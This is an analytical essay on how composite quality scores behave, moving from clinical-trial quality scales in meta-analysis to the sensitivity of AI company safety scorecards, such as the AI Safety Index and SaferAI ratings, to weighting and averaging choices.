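Emerson, Burdick and colleagues (1990), in *An empirical study of the possible relation of treatment differences to quality scores*, examined 107 trials from seven meta-analyses. They found no relation between a trial's total quality score and either the size of the treatment effect or how much the effects varied.

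Moher and colleagues found that trials with low quality scores reported larger treatment benefits. They chose 11 meta-analyses with 127 trials and 10,492 patients, covering digestive and circulatory diseases, mental health, stroke, and pregnancy and childbirth. They blacked out authors' names, funders and other identifying details, then scored each trial from 0 to 5 on a scale that Alejandro Jadad and colleagues had developed for pain research. The scale gives points for describing randomisation, double-blinding, and patients who dropped out. Trials that scored 2 or less showed a treatment benefit 34% larger than trials that scored 3 or more, with a confidence interval of 17% to 48%. Treatments cut the odds of a bad outcome by 52% in the low-scoring trials and by 29% in the high-scoring ones.

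That result supports using a total score. The total seems to have captured something besides poor allocation concealment, which on its own went with a 37% exaggeration of benefit. When Moher and colleagues looked only at trials that had reported concealment inadequately, low scorers still showed a 27% larger benefit. They concluded that there was no compelling evidence for choosing scales over components or the reverse.

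The scale had unusual advantages. Its three items are all closely related to bias, and Moher and colleagues found no other scale developed by accepted methods. They also warned that other criteria might give a different result. The finding supports a short scale with well-chosen items much more than the 25 scales as a group.

*Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) examined 276 trials from 26 meta-analyses in heart disease, infectious disease, paediatrics and surgery. It tested 24 individual quality measures taken from published scales, such as whether caregivers were blinded or a trial ran at several hospitals. None significantly predicted the trials' results, though some should have if total scores fail only because they blur their components. The ratios between the odds ratios of high- and low-quality trials ranged from 0.83 to 1.26,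 where 1 means no difference.

Within single medical fields, some measures did matter, in seven cases. The ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.74, in inconsistent directions. A flaw that exaggerates a treatment's effect in one field may hide it in another. A scale can't have the right weights for medicine in general if the right weights differ by field, and a reviewer can't assume that one component always matters.

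### Why a total can lose the information in its parts

In 1994 the epidemiologist Sander Greenland attacked quality scoring as a form of "subjectivity masquerading as objectivity" and warned that it could hide the reasons why studies disagree. In 2001 he and Keith O'Rourke published a more formal account, whose core needs only a little algebra.

Suppose a treatment has a true effect θ, measured as the logarithm of the relative risk so that effects add up. A trial either has flaw 1 or doesn't, so x₁ is 1 or 0, and likewise for x₂ and the rest. Flaw 1 shifts the trial's result by β₁, flaw 2 by β₂. On average, the trial will report

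y = θ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The maker of a scale doesn't know the βs. The maker chooses weights instead and takes points off for each flaw, so that the total deduction is

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

A reviewer who then looks for a relation between results and scores is fitting y = θ + cD, where c is the shift in the result for each point deducted. Written out, this is θ + cw₁x₁ + cw₂x₂ and so on. It matches the first equation for every combination of flaws only if β₁ = cw₁, β₂ = cw₂ and so on, which means that every flaw's effect must be the same multiple of its weight. If poor blinding distorts results three times as much as poor randomisation, the scale must deduct three times as many points for it, and it must deduct none for a flaw that doesn't distort results.

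Scales deduct points for every flaw, so all the weights are positive. If one flaw exaggerates the treatment's benefit and another understates it, their βs have opposite signs, and no single c can fit both.

Suppose a drug's true relative risk is 0.80, and a scale gives a flawless trial 5 points and deducts one for each flaw. In trial 1, the people judging the outcomes know who got the drug, which multiplies the estimated relative risk by 0.75. In trial 2, many patients in the comparison group also take the drug, which makes the groups more alike and multiplies the estimate by 1.25.

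| | Flaw | Score | Relative risk the trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | Outcome assessors know the treatment | 4 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| Trial 2 | Comparison patients take the drug | 4 | 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00 |

The two trials have equal scores, but one reports a 40% reduction in risk and the other reports none. A reviewer could not explain the difference from the scores alone. A third trial with both flaws has the lowest score, 3, but it reports a risk ratio of 0.80 × 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.75, which is the closest of the three to the true value of 0.80.

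Changing the weights doesn't help. If the reviewer decides that blinding matters more and deducts two points for a lack of it, trial 1 scores 3 and trial 2 scores 4, so a higher score goes with a higher relative risk. Extending that trend to a flawless trial with 5 points gives a relative risk of 1.00 × (1.00/0.60), or 1.67, and a useful drug appears to raise the risk by two-thirds. Correcting each trial for its own flaw gives a relative risk of 0.80 in both cases (0.60/0.75 and 1.00/1.25).

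That correction works only because the example supplies the 0.75 and the 1.25. In practice a reviewer has to estimate them from the trials, and the 2002 study of 24 measures suggests that estimates from one field may not hold in another. Looking at components lets a reviewer estimate the right weights from the results, if there are enough trials.

Jüni and colleagues drew a lesson for reading studies such as Emerson's. If total scores are unrelated to results, the totals alone don't show whether no flaw matters, a flaw matters but has too little weight to show up in the total, or several flaws matter and cancel out.

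Multiplying each trial's weight by its quality score has another problem. Jüni and colleagues pointed out that a trial scoring 40 out of 100 would then count as much as one with half as much information that scored 80. If the larger trial reports a biased relative risk of 0.60 and the smaller, sound one reports the true 0.80, an ordinary meta-analysis gives the larger trial twice the weight and produces an average of about 0.66. With quality weights the two count equally and the average is about 0.69, so most of the bias remains. Greenland and O'Rourke went further, arguing that even if quality were a single thing that a score measured perfectly, weighting by it would leave a biased answer. They did allow a role for scores rebuilt to track bias as closely as possible.

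### Reviewers gave up most of the scales

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health research, favored components over scales earlier than ordinary journals did. Moher and colleagues examined 240 meta-analyses published up to 1995. All 36 from Cochrane assessed the quality of their trials, and 33 used components, while none used a scale. Of the 204 from ordinary journals, only 78 assessed quality, and 52 of those used a scale. Cochrane now has its own risk-of-bias tools, which judge each type of bias separately.

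Of the 114 meta-analyses in Moher's sample that assessed trial quality, only 29 used the assessments in their calculations. Moher's team identified 21 instruments in the sample and found no sign that anyone had validated any of them by established procedures.

Jadad, whose scale had done well in Moher's test, also came to have doubts. In *The merits of measuring the quality of clinical trials*, a letter answering a critic, Jadad (2009) agreed with most of the criticism. He noted the scale's narrow scope and the lack of evidence for it beyond some early studies. He also thought it unclear whether assessing trial quality at all was "necessary, possible or even beneficial".

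Researchers still use quality scores. *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* (2008) proposed a new way to adjust the pooled result for measured differences in method, and the model is still in use. A review of Crohn's disease drugs, *Comparative Efficacy of Subcutaneous Versus Intravenous Interleukin 12/23 Inhibitors*, used it to adjust each study's weight by its quality ranking. Researchers also use total scores to rate meta-analyses themselves. *Prognostic value of Prognostic Nutritional Index in cancer* gave each meta-analysis up to 11 points and called it high quality at 8 or more. One with 8 points counted as having no serious risk of bias, regardless of which three items it had missed.

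### A trial has a result and a company does not

Some of these problems also apply to scoring AI companies. Trial reviewers mostly worked from reports of trials. As Moher and colleagues noted, a biased trial could score well if its report was thorough, and a sound trial could score badly if its report was poor. Jüni and colleagues cite a survey of 122 antidepressant trials in which only one report described how the researchers had randomised patients. Some reviewers assumed that anything missing from a report had not been done, partly because poor reporting often went with poor methods. Graders of AI companies must decide whether to make the same assumption when a company publishes nothing on a topic, and they have less evidence to guide them.

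The problem of opposite signs probably matters less for safety scorecards. A flaw in a trial can push the result up or down, whereas nearly all the items on a safety scorecard should make a company safer. One exception is releasing a model's weights, which Mistral does so that customers can add their own controls. It also means that the developer can't withdraw the model from someone who misuses it. Openness may deserve to earn points for some risks and lose them for others, much as the effect of some trial flaws differs between surgery and paediatrics.

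The weights in an AI safety scorecard also need to match real effects, but researchers can't check them the way they can in medicine. The trials in a meta-analysis all test much the same treatment, so their results should be broadly similar if none are biased. Researchers can therefore compare trials that have a flaw with trials that lack it and attribute some of the difference to the flaw. Every figure above for the effect of a flaw comes from such a comparison. AI companies build different models for different users, and the disasters that the scorecards focus on most have not happened, so there is no shared outcome against which to check the weight given to each domain.

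Even with a good measure of harm for each company and no noise in the data, estimating a baseline and a separate effect for each of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators would take at least 38 companies, and the index covers nine. The 2002 study had 276 trials for 24 measures and still found no reliable effect.

Quality scales for clinical trials lost their standing because people tested them against trial results and the scales failed. Nobody can run that test on a company's safety scorecard, so the absence of evidence against scorecards does not show that their weights are sound.

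Jüni and colleagues still saw one use for composite scales, which was comparing whole populations of trials. Emerson's team had found, for example, that average quality scores rose by 9% per decade over three decades. A mistake about any one trial has less effect on an average over many. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a claim about the whole industry, such as that companies' average score is rising. But with nine companies, one or two could noticeably change even that average.

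A researcher could repeat the first half of the heparin study on AI companies by changing the weights or the scorecard and checking whether the companies' ranking changes.

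## How much do the rankings depend on the weights?

Anyone can reweight the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute publishes a letter grade for every company in every domain. The table below shows the Summer 2026 grades with their grade-point values. The "Average" column is the unweighted average of the six values, and the last column is the institute's published total.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average | Published total |
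|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.3) | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | D+ (1.3) | B (3.0) | B+ (3.3) | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) | C (2.0) | B- (2.7) | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | C- (1.7) | B- (2.7) | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ (1.3) | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | 1.05 | 1.32 |
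| Z.ai | F (0) | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.0) | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0) | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- (0.7) | F (0) | D (1.0) | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.0) | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) | 0.12 | 0.33 |

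The averages are 0.06 to 0.31 below the published totals. The institute calculates its totals from unrounded domain scores, but it seems to round those scores down when it assigns domain letters, as it does for the overall grades. A C+ in the table can therefore stand for any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F for any score under 0.7.

Alibaba Cloud's letter grade is at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain, but its overall score is 0.01 lower. Z.ai must therefore have a higher decimal score in at least one domain where both received the same letter, though the published figures don't show which. The calculations below use the letters, so the decimals could change the results where two companies are close.

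### Most pairs keep their order

Of the 36 pairs of companies, 31 keep their order or tie under any set of domain weights. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's are at least as good as Meta's. So if the scores are based on letter grades, no choice of weights can put those four in a different order, and none can move Mistral out of last place.

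The other five pairs can change order. The last column of the table below gives the weight on Current Harms at which each pair reverses, if the other five domains split the remaining weight equally. The institute gives Current Harms a weight of 16.7%.

| Ahead now | Behind now | Where the company behind does better | Order reverses if Current Harms counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Z.ai | Current Harms | more than 44% |
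| Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Current Harms | more than 39% |
| Z.ai | xAI | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks | less than 10.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks | less than 3.4% |
| xAI | DeepSeek | Current Harms | more than 36% |

Current Harms matters in all five because its scores fit the overall order least well. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta in that domain, and xAI gets an F.

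Dropping the domain lifts xAI from seventh place to fifth, with an average of 0.54 over the remaining five domains, against 0.48 for Alibaba and 0.34 for Z.ai. A reader who only cares about catastrophic risks might ignore the domain, which covers things like watermarking and user privacy. A reader who cares mostly about present-day harm might give it half the total weight, which would put xAI eighth, behind DeepSeek, and drop Meta to sixth, behind both Alibaba and Z.ai. The two readers would have the same top three, but much of the rest of their rankings would differ.

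xAI's rise depends partly on the decimals. Its F in Current Harms could stand for a score of 0 or a score of 0.6. If the unrounded score is below about 0.25, xAI is certainly fifth once the domain is gone. If it is close to 0.7, xAI would gain little or nothing.

Removing any other single domain leaves the order unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba tie without Governance. Weighting each domain by its number of indicators, which would raise Information Sharing's weight to 27%, also does not change the order.

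Removing Current Harms moves xAI up two places and Z.ai down two. The rank correlation with the published order is still about 0.93, which looks like near-perfect agreement even with two-place moves among only nine companies.

### Which of these results survive the decimals?

Anthropic matches or beats OpenAI in every domain except Risk Assessment, where the institute says OpenAI leads, although both companies have a C+. So in principle, a large enough weight on that domain would put OpenAI first.

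If the other five domains kept equal weights, Risk Assessment would have to make up more than half of the total for OpenAI to pass Anthropic. Anthropic's published total is 0.38 higher, which is 2.28 points summed over the six domains. OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment must be under 0.4, since both scores lie between 2.3 and 2.7.

No choice of weights or rounding can reverse the order between the top three companies and the bottom six. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a strictly higher letter grade than each of the other six in every domain, which fixes the order of 18 of the 36 pairs in this sense. If the six domains were unrelated, one company would beat the other in all six in only about one pair in 32, so we would expect about one such pair among the 36.

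The OECD handbook describes a more generous test, called the benefit of the doubt, which gives each country the weights that favor it most and compares its score with the best performer's. Anthropic has the best letter, or shares it, in every domain, so each company's most favorable result is the ratio of its score to Anthropic's in the domain where that ratio is highest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach 100% because they tie with Anthropic in Risk Assessment. Whatever the weights, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba reach at most 63% of Anthropic's score, Meta through its safety framework and the other two through Current Harms. The maximum is 37% for xAI, 26% for DeepSeek and 21% for Mistral.

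### SaferAI's middle is much looser

The table gives the scores from Stelling and colleagues for the four equally weighted dimensions of SaferAI's ratings. The last column shows each company's highest and lowest rank when one dimension is left out and the other three are averaged.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Rank with one dimension dropped |
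|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 1–2 |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 3–5 |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 3–6 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 3–7 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 4–9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 6–7 |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 5–9 |
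| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 8–9 |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 10–11 |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10–12 |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 11–12 |

Only 33 of the 66 pairs keep their order whatever the weights, compared with 31 of 36 in the AI Safety Index. Part of the difference comes from the scoring scales. Percentages tie less often than letter grades, and a one-point lead in a single dimension can be enough to make a pair's order depend on the weights. For example, xAI beats Meta by one point in governance and trails in every other dimension, so it could pass Meta only if governance had more than 88% of the weight.

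First place is a closer call. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points in governance and 3 in risk treatment, while OpenAI leads by 6 in risk identification and 7 in risk analysis. Call the weight on governance g and let the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Anthropic's lead is then

14g − (6 + 7 − 3)(1 − g)/3

which is zero when g is 0.192. If governance falls from 25% to below about 19%, OpenAI comes first.

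The same calculation applies to Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind leads by 7 points in risk treatment, and Meta leads by 1, 6 and 4 points in the other three categories. If those three are weighted equally, Google DeepMind ranks above Meta when risk treatment has more than about 34% of the total weight.

The dimension scores are whole percentages, so the true thresholds could be several points higher or lower. But someone who thought governance documents were mostly paperwork, or that what matters is how a company responds to the risks it finds, could easily choose weights past either threshold.

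G42's third place also depends on governance. Without that dimension it would be fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which would tie for third. Microsoft moves the most. It would be fourth without risk identification, where it scored 7%, and ninth without risk treatment, its best dimension.

### A stated weight is not the weight a domain really has

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain in *Ratings and rankings* why equal weights seldom give equal influence. They imagine a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally when judging staff, and so averages the three scores. Suppose the scores are unrelated, but publication scores vary more from person to person, with a variance of 7 compared with 1 for each of the others. Publications then account for 7/9 (78%) of the variation in the final score, despite having a third of the weight, and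 the other two account for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

Rescaling the scores so that they all vary equally doesn't ensure that equal weights give them equal influence, because the scores may be correlated. Suppose a formula gives equal weight to teaching, administration and publications. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is related to publications, fixing a person's teaching score would remove about 66% of the variation in the total, while fixing the publication score would remove only 23%, so teaching matters nearly three times as much as publications.

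In real rankings, an indicator's influence can differ widely from its stated weight. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20%, but only about 9% of the influence by Paruolo and colleagues' measure. Opinion surveys of academics and recruiters had a stated weight of 50% and about 61% of the influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the stated weights of the four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%, but all four were about equally important. The indicators were so closely correlated with the total that the weights were "little more than cosmetic".

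Choosing better weights can't always fix this. Paruolo and colleagues tried it on five indices. For four of them, matching the importance that the makers had stated for the indicators required making some weights negative, so a better score on those indicators would lower the total.

The effective weight, an older measure that Paruolo and colleagues also discuss, is the share of the variance in companies' total scores that comes from one domain. It equals the covariance between the domain's weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total. They prefer their own measure because effective weights can be negative, but none are here. The figures below come from the two tables of scores above.

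| Scorecard and domain | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Index** | | |
| Risk Assessment | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| Current Harms | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| Safety Frameworks | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Existential Safety | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Governance | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Information Sharing | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| **SaferAI's ratings** | | |
| Risk identification | 25% | 20.4% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 16.8% |
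| Risk treatment | 25% | 31.1% |
| Risk governance | 25% | 31.7% |

Existential Safety has the least influence of the index's six domains. Six of the nine companies got an F and the best grade was a D+, so the grades varied too little for the weight to have much effect. If a panel grades every company harshly on existential safety because it thinks that domain matters most, it reduces the domain's effect on the ranking. In SaferAI's ratings, governance has almost twice the influence of risk analysis. Governance scores run from 7% to 49%, while no company scored above 28% on risk analysis.

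As in the Human Development Index, the domains in the AI Safety Index also largely repeat each other. Across companies, the Information Sharing grade predicts 97% of the variation in the average of the other five domains. For Current Harms, the figure is 55%. High correlations are easy to get with nine companies in two clear groups, but they explain why changing the weights affects the rankings so little. Domain scores may move together because companies with good practices in one domain tend to have them in others, or because more open companies look better in every domain. Changing the weights can't distinguish between these explanations.

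### What a full sensitivity analysis would include

The OECD handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis. An uncertainty analysis measures how much the scores and ranks could vary, given all the debatable choices behind an index. A sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation comes from each choice. The things to vary include which indicators to keep, errors in the data, how to fill in missing values, how to put the indicators on a common scale, how to weight them, and how to combine them.

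The handbook recommends varying all of these choices at once, because they can interact. It demonstrates this on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries. A computer draws a random combination of choices, calculates every country's rank, and repeats this many times. This gives a range of ranks for each country and the average number of places countries move from their original positions.

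In the simpler test of dropping one domain at a time, companies move an average of 0.09 places in the AI Safety Index, measured from their order by letter grade, and 0.75 places in SaferAI's ratings. This comparison somewhat favors the index, because each of its domains makes up a sixth of the total, compared with a quarter for SaferAI, it ranks fewer companies, and its letter grades hide small differences.

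Testing only small changes in the weights can also make an index look more robust than it is. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries and other jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, varied its two largest category weights by five percentage points. The new rankings all had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the original. In the AI Safety Index, taking five points from Current Harms and dividing them among the other domains also leaves every company's rank unchanged when scores are based on the letter grades, but removing the domain completely moves xAI up two places.

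In SaferAI's ratings, if five points of weight are taken from governance, whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher depends on where those points go. Spreading them evenly across the other categories leaves Anthropic 0.13 points ahead, while giving them all to risk analysis puts OpenAI ahead by 0.05. A gap that small is well within the rounding, so it is fair to treat the two companies as level.

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* follows the OECD handbook in designing another rating of AI developers, the AI Pluralism Index, which scores how far the people affected by AI can influence it. The protocol calls for leaving out each of the four pillars in turn and reporting how stable the ranks are. To handle missing evidence, it also calls for calculating each company's score twice more, once counting every unknown item as 0 and once as 1. The pilot results include scores and the share of indicators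 with evidence, but no rank-stability figures. No developer has evidence for more than about 40% of the indicators, so the range between the two extra scores must be wide.

### Ordinary or geometric averages

The handbook shows how a geometric average penalizes uneven profiles by comparing a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric averages are 2.14 and 6.

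The averaging method can change rankings a great deal. On the Technology Achievement Index with equal weights, South Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries by ordinary average and sixteenth by geometric average, while Belgium rises from fourteenth to ninth. Changing only the weights, by giving more weight to technology exports and university enrolment, moves South Korea to second. Finland stays in the top three throughout. Most of the movement is in the middle of the rankings, as it is with SaferAI's ratings.

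A geometric average doesn't work for the AI Safety Index. Meta and every company ranked below it have an F in Existential Safety, so six of the nine companies would tie on zero. The other three would keep their order, with 2.45 for Anthropic, 2.05 for OpenAI and 1.87 for Google DeepMind.

An index maker could avoid the zeros by giving an F some small value. Any value between 0 and 0.7, the value of a D-, produces the same order as the ordinary average of the letters, with Alibaba fifth and Z.ai sixth. The distances between companies do depend on the value chosen. Meta's geometric average, for example, is about 0.80 if an F is worth 0.1 and about 1.05 if it is worth 0.5.

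None of SaferAI's dimension scores is zero, and taking their geometric average puts OpenAI first, with 33.0 to Anthropic's 32.4. OpenAI's four scores lie between 28% and 38%, while Anthropic's run from 21% to 49%, so the change lowers Anthropic's overall score more. NVIDIA also passes xAI, whose 5% for risk treatment is the lowest score on that dimension. The other companies keep their places, except that Amazon breaks its tie with Microsoft.

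There is a good case against letting a strong score in one area of a safety scorecard make up for a weak score in another. A company with no plan for treating the risk from a dangerous model cannot contain it with a strong governance chapter. This argument slightly favours OpenAI's even scores over Anthropic's, and counts heavily against xAI's.

### The weights nobody can check

All these tests change only the weights between domains. The two scorecards differ greatly in how they handle weights within a domain.

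SaferAI's weights are public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet of evidence for an earlier edition of the index, reprints some of them. Governance is 25% of a company's total, decision-making is 25% of governance, and decision-making has four criteria with equal weights. Anthropic scored 25% for naming an owner for each risk, 0% for a management risk committee, 75% for rules on go/no-go decisions and 75% for escalation procedures. The average is 43.75%, which matches the 44% on the sheet. Each of the four criteria makes up about 1.6% of the total (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Having an executive risk officer makes up about 0.9%. A reader who thinks that is far too low can raise the weight and recalculate the total.

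Nobody outside the panel can test how much the AI Safety Index depends on the weights within each domain, because the institute doesn't publish them. The finding that 31 of 36 pairs of developers keep their order under any weights therefore applies only to the six domain weights. It takes the 54 domain grades as given, and each grade already depends on unpublished weights.

The gaps between companies' totals allow only a guess at how much the indicator weights matter. Moving a company up one grade in one domain, say from a C to a C+, adds 0.05 to its total. OpenAI would need seven or eight such steps, spread over the six domains, to match Anthropic, and Meta would need about fourteen to match Google DeepMind. Different indicator weights seem unlikely to close gaps that large. The gap between Alibaba and xAI is 0.22, or four or five steps, and most of xAI's shortfall comes from Current Harms.

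Reviewers' private weights can also affect grades most in that domain, because it mixes benchmarks, incidents and military work. Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected, according to the institute's summary, while reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, so both companies' grades probably depend on how much weight each reviewer gave to benchmarks.

The institute could make part of this testable with little effort. Publishing unrounded domain scores would settle the cases in which the letter grades are misleading, including Z.ai and Alibaba. Asking each reviewer to write down rough weights for the indicators would let others see whether the reviewers disagreed about the companies or about how much each indicator matters. Neither step would show that the weights are right. Greenland and O'Rourke's objection to quality scores for trials, that the weights have to match real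 effects, applies just as much to a ranking that stays the same when the weights change. The handbook likewise says that a robustness check is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index.

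## Do different scorecards rank the same companies alike?

Three scorecards from late 2025 cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI: the December edition of the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The table shows each company's rank among the five, with its score in brackets. The first two scorecards rate Google DeepMind, and the third rates Google as a whole.

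| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (34%) | 1 (46) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 2 (33%) | 3 (35) |
| Google | 3 (2.08) | 4 (20%) | 2 (41) |
| Meta | 5 (1.10) | 3 (21%) | 4 (31) |
| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 5 (16%) | 5 (14) |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 on the Transparency Index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives Meta 31, but the ranks are the same either way.

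Google's and xAI's ranks each differ by one place between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, and Meta's differs by two. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24), or 0.70. The last column below shows how often a random order of five companies would match a fixed order at least this closely.

| Scorecards compared | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation | Chance of doing as well by luck |
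|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 6 | 0.70 | 14 in 120 (11.7%) |
| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 4 | 0.80 | 8 in 120 (6.7%) |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.70 | 14 in 120 (11.7%) |

None of the three correlations reaches the 0.90 needed for significance with five companies. Their average, 0.73, is stronger evidence of agreement, because three random rankings of the companies would have an average correlation at least that high only about 1.5% of the time.

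Much of that agreement comes from Anthropic. Without it, the average correlation among the other four companies falls to 0.47. Three random rankings of the five companies would have the same company in first place 1 time in 25.

The scorecards agree on the order of seven of the ten pairs of companies, while random orders would agree on two or three. They disagree about OpenAI and Google, Google and Meta, and Meta and xAI. The companies in each of these pairs are next to each other when sorted by average rank. So a reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic does better than Meta on this kind of scorecard, but much less confident about whether Meta does better than xAI.

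xAI's rank above Meta is especially fragile. The two companies tie on the December letter grades, because xAI's lead in Information Sharing (a C against a D-) cancels Meta's lead in Current Harms (a D+ against an F) and their other four grades are identical. xAI's published lead of 0.07 must therefore come from decimals that the letter grades don't show. If Meta had been slightly ahead, the index's correlations with the other two scorecards would both have been 0.90.

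Using the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranks, which place Meta ahead of xAI, raises both correlations to 0.90, though the other two sets of scores are from 2025.

### Four companies on five scorecards

AI Lab Watch and the study of companies' promises to the White House can be added to the comparison for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The study of promises did not rate xAI.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency Index | AI Lab Watch | White House study |
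|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic comes first on four of the five scorecards and Meta comes last on four, while the order of OpenAI and Google in the middle varies. Where Anthropic isn't first or Meta isn't last, the margin is small. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, so scoring one indicator differently could have produced a tie for first place.

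The AI Safety Index and each of the other four scorecards rank the four companies in the same order except for one swap of adjacent companies, which gives a correlation of 0.80. The other four scorecards agree less with one another, with an average correlation of 0.53. The most likely reason is that the index is the broadest of the five and covers some of what each of the others rates. But with four companies, a random ranking has a 1 in 6 chance of matching a given ranking or being one such swap away from it.

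AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index rank the four companies in the same order, but for different reasons, so the match doesn't corroborate either ranking. In AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind leads OpenAI mainly because of its safety research and its planning for dangerous capabilities. On the Transparency Index, Google leads because it discloses more about how it built its model. Wan and colleagues credited Google with 33% of the indicators on acquiring training data and OpenAI with 8%. On access to the model, Google received 50% and OpenAI received none. OpenAI was ahead on risks, by 60% to 20%.

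### The result depends on which companies are compared

Limiting the comparison to the same five companies leaves out others that most pairs of scorecards share, so the correlations below use every company that both scorecards in a pair rate. Tied companies each get the average of their ranks.

| Scorecards compared | Companies in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and White House study | 8 | 0.86 |
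| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 7 | 0.71 |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.70 |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.54 |
| Transparency Index and White House study | 6 | −0.26 |

The highest correlation is partly due to the companies at the bottom of the list. SaferAI and the White House researchers both ranked NVIDIA seventh and Cohere eighth of the eight, well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Including some clearly weaker companies usually produces a higher correlation than comparing only close rivals.

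The lowest figure, which is slightly negative, is for the two scorecards with the most similar designs. Both are checklists of yes-or-no questions about what companies disclose.

IBM explains most of that. It scored 95 on the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, but 53.3% in the White House study, the lowest of the six shared companies. Without IBM, the correlation is 0.31. OpenAI also drops from first in the White House study to fifth of the six on the Transparency Index.

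The scorecards share a format but have different questions. On the Transparency Index, IBM earned all 34 points for the resources that went into its model, such as data and computing power. The White House commitments don't cover these, but they do cover areas where the largest AI companies do well, such as red-teaming and sharing information with governments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places in the White House study. The five members that Wan and colleagues rated on the Transparency Index were in the middle, behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses.

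The White House researchers also stopped collecting evidence earlier, at the end of 2024, while the Transparency Index covers flagship models as of May 2025. IBM may have changed in the meantime, but a few months are unlikely to explain a move from last to first.

### Why SaferAI puts Meta above Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues noticed that their ranking differed from others, and gave Meta and Google DeepMind as an example. They scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20% (21% in the later copy) and Meta at 5%. The AI Safety Index also put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

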